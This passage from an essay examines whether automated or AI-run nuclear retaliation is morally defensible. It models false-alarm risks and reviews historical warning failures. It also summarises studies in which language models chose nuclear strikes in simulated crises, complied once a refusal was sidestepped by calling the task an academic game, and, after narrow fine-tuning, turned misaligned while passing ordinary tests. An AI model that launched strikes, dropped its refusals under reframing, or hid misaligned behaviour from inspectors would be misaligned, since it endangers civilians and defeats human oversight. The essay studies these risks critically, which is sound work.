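But Lewis thought real deterrence required nothing so drastic, and he wanted any retaliation to depend on what people knew after the attack. A machine set in advance to destroy cities could not meet that condition, so he would presumably have condemned anyone who actually built one.

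The irrevocable machine has no special advantage for those who think, as Scanlon mostly does, that intentions are irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. They would ask the same questions whether a president plans to give an order or has already pressed a switch: how many people the arrangement endangers, how likely the harm is, and what could justify it. McMahan cares about wrongful intentions in other contexts, but he too would judge a nuclear deterrent mainly by the risk that someone will use it. On either view, replacing a leader with a machine is an improvement only if it makes a massacre less likely.

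## Whether a machine makes wrongful killing more or less likely

A state can launch its missiles wrongfully in two ways. It can retaliate after a real attack, when retaliation would only add to the dead, or it can fire because of a false alarm. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack in a given year and *r* the chance that the state retaliates after one. Let *f* be the yearly chance of a serious false alarm and *m* the chance that such an alarm leads to a launch. When these chances are small, the yearly chance of a wrongful launch is about

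*ar* + *fm*.

A machine may lower *a*, the chance of an attack, if enemies fear it more than they fear a president. It raises *r*, the chance of retaliation after an attack, because nobody can change their mind. It may also raise *m*, the chance of a mistaken launch, because nobody can notice a mistake in time.

### The same figures, opposite conclusions

The figures in this table are made up. They assume that the machine halves the chance of an attack, which is generous because the experiments on automated threats gave mixed results.

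| | Human-held threat | Machine-held threat |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack, *a* | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Retaliation after an attack, *r* | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Serious false alarm, *f* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Launch after a false alarm, *m* | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Wrongful launch, *ar* + *fm* | 0.00075 | 0.000995 |
| Strikes by both sides, *a*(1 + *r*) + *fm* | 0.00175 | 0.001495 |

The machine's owner is half as likely to suffer an attack but about a third more likely to commit a massacre. Mistakes account for a fifteenth of the risk of a wrongful launch when a person is in charge, and for half of it when the machine is. The two arrangements are equally risky when the machine's *m* is

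(0.00075 − 0.000495) / 0.05 ≈ 0.005,

or one launch for every 200 serious false alarms.

The last row also counts the enemy's first strike, and the machine does better on that total. A consequentialist who thinks all these strikes equally bad should therefore prefer the machine. Someone who accepts the same figures but cares most about not committing a massacre should prefer the human, and might prefer to have no deterrent at all, which would reduce that risk to zero. McMahan's argument from risk allows for positions in between. On these figures, anyone who thinks causing a death is more than about twice as bad as failing to prevent one should consider the machine worse.

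The consequentialist's case for the machine is weaker than the table suggests, because a country struck by mistake may strike back. If it does so with probability *s*, the totals become

human-held: 0.00175 + 0.00005*s*;

machine-held: 0.001495 + 0.0005*s*.

The machine loses its advantage once *s* exceeds about 0.57. A nuclear power with submarines at sea could well be more likely than that to retaliate.

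Some people think retaliation after a real attack can be right, as Gauthier did in 1984. For them, only mistaken retaliation is wrongful, and the machine makes that ten times as likely. They therefore have their own strong reason not to automate retaliation.

### How people stopped the false alarms

The value of *f* depends greatly on what counts as a false alarm. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that duty officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to the next stage, which brings in senior commanders, and none had ever led to the last, which brings in the president. The figure of 0.05 in the example counts only alarms that reach a president, at an assumed rate of one every twenty years. Officers dismiss nearly all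 the others, so replacing the officers with a machine might increase *f* as well as *m*.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, computers at three command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The cause was software that simulated an attack to test the computers. Officials told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. The simulation had somehow crossed into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assessed warnings, and NORAD could never reproduce the fault. Radar sites detected no missiles. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough to make people skeptical, according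 to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

The next serious failure came on June 3, 1980, when screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching and, eighteen seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post rejected the data within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing zeros with twos in the messages that gave the number of missiles launched.

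On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such errors had failed.

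A machine could apply much of this reasoning. It could wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning, or reject numbers that make no sense. But these three alarms had different causes, and programmers can write rules only for failures they have thought of. Fixed rules also help an enemy who learns them. If a machine ignored any attack of five missiles or fewer, an enemy could fire five without setting it off.

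Observers disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater thought the country had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had caught the computer's error. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false reports were still occurring after the repairs (GAO). On either view, the safeguard that worked was human checking, which an irrevocable machine would remove.

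### Human error

People did not always judge so well. In November 1979, eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. In another alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone in the middle of the night that 250 missiles were coming, and then, in a second call, that there were 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980, which seems more likely because the November alarm came in the morning.

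In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, report that, by some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. Other accounts say the submarine was never close to firing it. If the first version is right, Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war that the captain had nearly started. A machine in the captain's place might not have panicked, but if something else had gone wrong, there would have been no second officer to overrule it.

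People can also miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were busy tracing bad data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Research on other kinds of detection suggests this worry is reasonable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people, and the AI models trained on their labels, overlooked more targets when targets were rarer. Nuclear attacks are about as rare as a target can be, since no warning officer has ever seen one.

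An officer who believes a false alarm may help kill millions of people in a country that has not attacked, while one who dismisses a real attack may prevent a retaliation that would have been wrong anyway. The second mistake does harm mainly if an enemy expects officers to make it and is therefore more willing to attack.

### How an automatic system can fail

Nuclear command systems must always fire when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) includes both demands in its account of what deterrence requires. The demands conflict when the evidence is poor. A machine set to fire when in doubt will have a high *m*, while one set to hold fire may miss a real attack.

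Machine learning does not remove this conflict. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, points out that engineers normally train a detector on many examples, and that data on nuclear launches are scarce. They can simulate more, but a detector that learns from statistical patterns will still sometimes be wrong. AI has become far more capable since then, but there is still no record of real nuclear attacks to train it on.

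Testing cannot easily fill the gap. *GW-FALCON* (2026), a study of detectors in astronomy, notes that a test record with no false alarms does not show that the true rate is zero. In the example, the machine's *m* has to be below about 0.005 for it to be the safer choice. But a machine whose *m* was exactly 0.005 would still have a chance of

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

of getting through 600 serious false alarms without a launch. At one such alarm every twenty years, it would take 12,000 years to collect 600. Engineers could simulate them in an afternoon, but they would be testing the machine only on alarms they had been able to imagine.

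The rarity of attacks creates another problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that when real targets are rare, false alerts can swamp even an accurate detector. In the example, if every real attack sets off an alarm, the chance that a given alarm is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2 percent

with a human in charge. With the machine, it falls to about 1 percent, because the machine has made real attacks rarer. The better a deterrent works, the more reason there is to doubt any warning that it has failed.

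So far *m* has covered only accidental errors, but an intruder might cause a false alarm on purpose. Avin and Amadae explain that machine learning gives attackers new methods, because they can design inputs that reliably make a trained system respond wrongly. Tamburrini gives the example of image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches after barely visible changes to the pictures. A failure rate of one in a hundred does not protect against someone who can find that one case and reproduce it. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) includes faked signals and false-flag operations among the dangers to an automated launch system. A third country or a terrorist group might use these to make one state fire at another. Hackers could deceive a president too, but they would also have to deceive everyone else who might stop the launch.

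Requiring a person to confirm the launch helps only if that person is willing to overrule the machine. Suppose the machine wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred. An officer who rejects nine out of ten of these errors lowers *m* to 0.001, the same as for the human-held threat in the example. One who approves whatever the machine recommends leaves *m* at 0.01. Tamburrini warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over contrary human judgment. He adds that careful checking may use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

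The risk also depends heavily on what triggers the machine. A system that required nuclear explosions on its own territory would not have responded to the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. It might even lower *m* for the leader, who could wait out a doubtful warning, as Yarynich said of Perimeter. It could still mistake a terrorist's bomb for an attack by another state, but that would probably be much rarer than an ordinary false alarm. The risk is greatest if the machine acts on warnings alone, as Lowther and McGiffin's would have to.

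### What nobody can estimate

The closest published estimate of *fm* comes from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They modeled the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. Their median was 0.009, but their 90 percent range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold difference.

They knew least about *m*. In an *Appendix and Supplement* to the paper, Barrett and colleagues (2013) found no case of a leader facing such an alarm in a crisis, so they treated every value of *m* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calmer times they had one case, from 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm and the leaders did not fire. If one starts by treating every value as equally likely and then observes one alarm without a launch, the average estimate of *m* is

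(0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

The estimate that leaders would launch in a third of such cases mostly reflects how little evidence there is, so it does not show that they are that reckless. If they were, a machine that launched in only one case in a hundred would be a large improvement.

The chance of a real attack is just as uncertain. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. That figure includes wars that start by mistake, so it is not an estimate of *a*. But if *a* were near 1 percent and the machine still halved it, the machine would be the better choice even for someone who cared only about not committing a massacre. With the other figures unchanged, this is true whenever *a* for the human-held threat is above about 0.22 percent. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have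 threatened to become nuclear war but declined to estimate its probability, because doing so would have taken considerable guesswork.

Because of this uncertainty, a consequentialist cannot show that the machine would reduce the number of strikes, and an opponent cannot show that it would make its owner more likely to commit a massacre. Kavka's premise about catastrophes does not resolve this, because either choice could end in a massacre. The wrongful intentions principle is easier to apply, since someone who relies on it can condemn a threat without knowing any of these figures. However, a government cannot use it to determine which of two arrangements is less likely to kill people.

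The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out that comparing options can be useful even when nobody knows the overall risk. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of keeping American and Russian missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. If both countries did this convincingly, the median chance of a launch on a false alarm would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year. If only one did, it would fall to 0.005. These figures are as uncertain as the rest, but the benefit does not depend on frightening anyone more. A leader who wants to justify using a machine because decisions have become too hurried should first explain why he cannot give people more time.

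## AI systems that could refuse: training, character and responsibility

Chris McGuire says on ChinaTalk that Russia, unlike the United States, has automated its retaliation because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon." American commanders are confident that their crews would obey, so McGuire thinks a machine would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit. Wiring a sensor to a missile removes the risk of disobedience, but an AI system that could understand its orders and the consequences of obeying them might refuse.

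### A trigger or an officer

Kahn's doomsday computer only counts explosions, because its designers decided beforehand how it would respond to any count. Modern warning software is far more complicated, but if it only estimates the chance that an attack is under way, and a fixed rule then determines the response, it is still a trigger, which can be wrong about the facts but doesn't consider whether to fire.

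Agents built on language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, plan, act in several steps and choose when to ask a person for help. Programmers can write a rule about when an agent must ask, but *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that the model still has to interpret the rule. It would also have to interpret an instruction to retaliate "if the country suffers a nuclear attack," including whether one bomb of unknown origin counts. An agent would decide this at the time of the event, whereas the designers of a fixed trigger have to decide it in advance.

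Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody should expect prudence from an autonomous weapon, because it cannot step outside its instructions and use common sense. Language models have since become much better at interpreting context. But prudence would be a serious defect in a retaliation-agent, since a prudent system might not retaliate if retaliation had become pointless.

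Kavka's second paradox was that a rational and morally good leader cannot intend to retaliate when he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to. Nothing in the argument requires the leader to be human. If an AI system weighs reasons correctly and acts on them, it cannot have the intention either. Its makers would have to build something else:

- a system with bad values, which cares more about revenge than about innocent people;
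- an irrational system, which recognizes the reasons against firing and fires anyway;
- a deceived system, which does not know that its missiles are real;
- a system that does not weigh moral reasons at all.

Kavka mentions in a footnote that a leader might try to become irrational, but he thinks this is less likely to work than changing one's moral beliefs. He also allows that a leader could escape the problem by changing his beliefs about the facts. Engineers could deceive a machine much more easily than people can deliberately deceive themselves.

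The last option, a system that judges only whether an attack has happened and whether its orders are genuine, looks the most attractive. It could refuse to fire on a false alarm, which would make it safer than a crude trigger, but it would never refuse out of mercy. Its makers would be in the same moral position as people who arm a fixed device. It is doubtful that anyone could build such a system from a language model, because these models learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgments.

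### Language models in simulated crises

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy a rival that could not strike back. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine answered once Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. That description was true in the experiment, but the makers of a real launch system would be lying if they used it to get the system to comply.

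In a version of the prompt where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality, but the model sometimes raised moral considerations anyway. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs that contained moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent cautions that the model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral words may not have caused the restraint. Other models showed little restraint, and GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time in every version and language.

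Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran longer contests in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a lesser strike or threat. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

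GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne suspects that its training had set a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, though he could not inspect that training. The result weakens the hope that a well-behaved model would refuse to launch, because a real launch system would work under a very tight deadline.

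A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though the models threatened nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent. The setting probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest, and some faced certain defeat, whereas Jensen's picked one of five courses of action for a country they were advising.

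Jensen and colleagues also put every question to each model five times. On escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. No one could rely on such a model either to retaliate or to refuse. More capable models will not necessarily be more restrained. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes 14,400 simulations of AI agents in which stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic behavior.

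None of these experiments reproduced the situation of Kavka's nation N. Touchent's rival was defenseless, and Payne's countries both still had something to win. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game in which 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch, but the loser had no warning of the missiles in any of them. Whether a warned model would have fired back is an open question. The three studies of nuclear decisions also tested general-purpose models, whereas a government would train a launch system specially. The studies are therefore better evidence about the models its engineers would start with than about the finished system.

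### What else the training might teach

Engineers who wanted dependable retaliation would have to train the reluctance out of the model. This kind of narrow training can have much wider effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after being trained only to write insecure computer code, began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

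Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not behave this way. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so weakened safety training cannot be the whole explanation. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), other researchers found that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 percent of unrelated prompts.

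Kavka worried that a leader who hardened himself to retaliate might become capable of other terrible things, and these results suggest that the same could happen to a machine. Training a model to carry out a massacre after an attack might also make it more likely to strike first or to deceive the people supervising it.

Engineers can limit the damage. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 examples of good behavior were enough to correct a model trained on insecure code. Engineers could also present retaliation during training as a lawful duty, so that the model did not learn it as misconduct. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the usual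 test questions, but 22.3 percent when asked to format its answers as code. A model told during training that the bad behavior was acceptable also behaved well except when a prompt resembled its training. A launch system trained in this way might pass peacetime inspections and still be dangerous in a crisis.

The distance between the training and a new situation also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models misbehaved less as prompts became less like their training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 tests. Effects on distant tasks, such as giving financial advice, would hardly matter in a launch system because it would never perform them. The situations closest to one in which the system is justifiably confident that an attack has happened are a doubtful alarm and an enemy who seems about to attack. Misplaced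 willingness to fire would do the most harm in those situations.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs and how robust it is. Wang and colleagues traced it to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to villainous characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked similar patterns to stories about villains and domination in the text models learn from. Li's team rejects the idea that the model takes on an evil character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that results can depend on something as trivial as the length of the training answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to make results from different models easier to compare. They note that the rival explanations cannot yet be tested against one another because each is based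 on different models and data.

None of these teams trained a model to retaliate, and such training might not have the same effect as training on bad medical advice. If stories about villains are the cause, a detector trained only on radar and satellite data should not have this problem, since its training data contains no stories. The findings are most relevant to a government that trained a general-purpose language model to fire. Its engineers might look for a gentler training method that taught the model to fire without changing its other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and did not find one that clearly achieved this.

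### Whether a machine can be corrupted

A leader who trains an AI system to retaliate avoids the original form of Kavka's third paradox, because he does not have to corrupt himself. Instead, he makes the system willing to do wrong. If the system can have real intentions, this seems to breach the principle against causing others to intend wrong. McMahan gave a reason to doubt a strict version of that principle, but the bad pilot in his example already wanted to kill the children, whereas the leader creates the system's intention himself.

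In one way this is worse than self-corruption. Kavka imagined a person who sacrifices his own virtue to save others, and admired him for it. A leader who trains a machine sacrifices the machine's virtue, and the machine has no chance to agree. A missile officer at least volunteers as an adult and can resign.

Training a model from the start to retaliate is hard to defend on the ground that the model never had any virtue to lose. Parents who raised a child from birth to be a murderer could hardly defend themselves by saying that the child had never been good. Kavka's virtue preservation principle doesn't cover this case, however. It applies only to retraining a model that used to refuse, which takes away a virtue the model had.

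The claim that software cannot be corrupted because it has no moral standing rests on two assumptions. The first is that the system cannot be wronged, perhaps because it has no experiences and nothing matters to it. The second is that it cannot do wrong, because it does not really intend anything or understand what killing is. The second can be true without the first, since a baby cannot do wrong but can be wronged. Dismissing every objection about corruption requires both assumptions, and neither follows merely from the fact that the system runs on a computer. The way the system talks does not settle the matter either, since Claude's remarks about moral cost might reflect some understanding or might only imitate the human writing it learned from.

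If both assumptions are true, the leader has not corrupted anyone, but he also bears the blame alone. He has built an elaborate trigger, and every objection to arming a fixed device applies to what he has done. The reply also does not address the danger that the effects of training will spread to other behavior, which exists whether or not the machine has a mind.

A leader worried about corrupting the system's values could leave them alone and bluff, by installing a model he expected to refuse to launch and announcing that it would launch. Neither the officers nor the machine would have to be willing to kill. But a model is easier to test than a president, because an enemy who stole a copy could run it through thousands of simulated attacks and count how often it launched.

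### Who answers for the launch

If the machine makes the final decision, it may seem that nobody is to blame for what it does. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes make unexpected choices, and they cannot control what it learns after it leaves them. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless if it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. According to *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), there is a similar problem in existing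 law, because autonomous AI agents are not formally accountable and it is very hard to determine who is responsible when they cause harm.

Biggar holds the people who launch the weapon responsible. He thinks they must consider the worst that could happen and be satisfied that it is worth risking. If it is not, they should accept defeat. Walzer took the same view of automatic deterrents. On this view, people are answerable for what a machine does even when they cannot control all of it, because they chose to release it.

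Sparrow could answer that an officer who recklessly sends out an unreliable aircraft deserves some blame, but less than one who orders his men to shoot prisoners. Some of the blame for the dead soldiers would then belong to nobody. This is a reasonable point about the battlefield, where the machine did something no one had asked for.

The argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine does has much less force when the machine retaliates as planned. The government chose the cities and the conditions for launch, and it had years to think about them. It also had to announce what the machine would do, because a secret threat deters nobody. A leader who publicly warned that an attack would bring the destruction of the attacker's cities is responsible when the machine carries out that threat, because he cannot claim that he did not foresee it.

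A gap in responsibility can still arise if the system does something its makers did not announce, such as striking the wrong country or treating a terrorist's bomb as an act of war. A system that reasons has more discretion than a fixed trigger, so this could happen more often, giving its makers more room for excuses. But their excuse would be weak if they had trained it to kill, knowing that training on a narrow task can affect a system's behavior more broadly.

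The people who built and armed the machine would be responsible for its attack even if they had all died before it fired and nobody was left to put on trial. In the same way, a president who ordered a massacre would be responsible for it even if he died in the next explosion.
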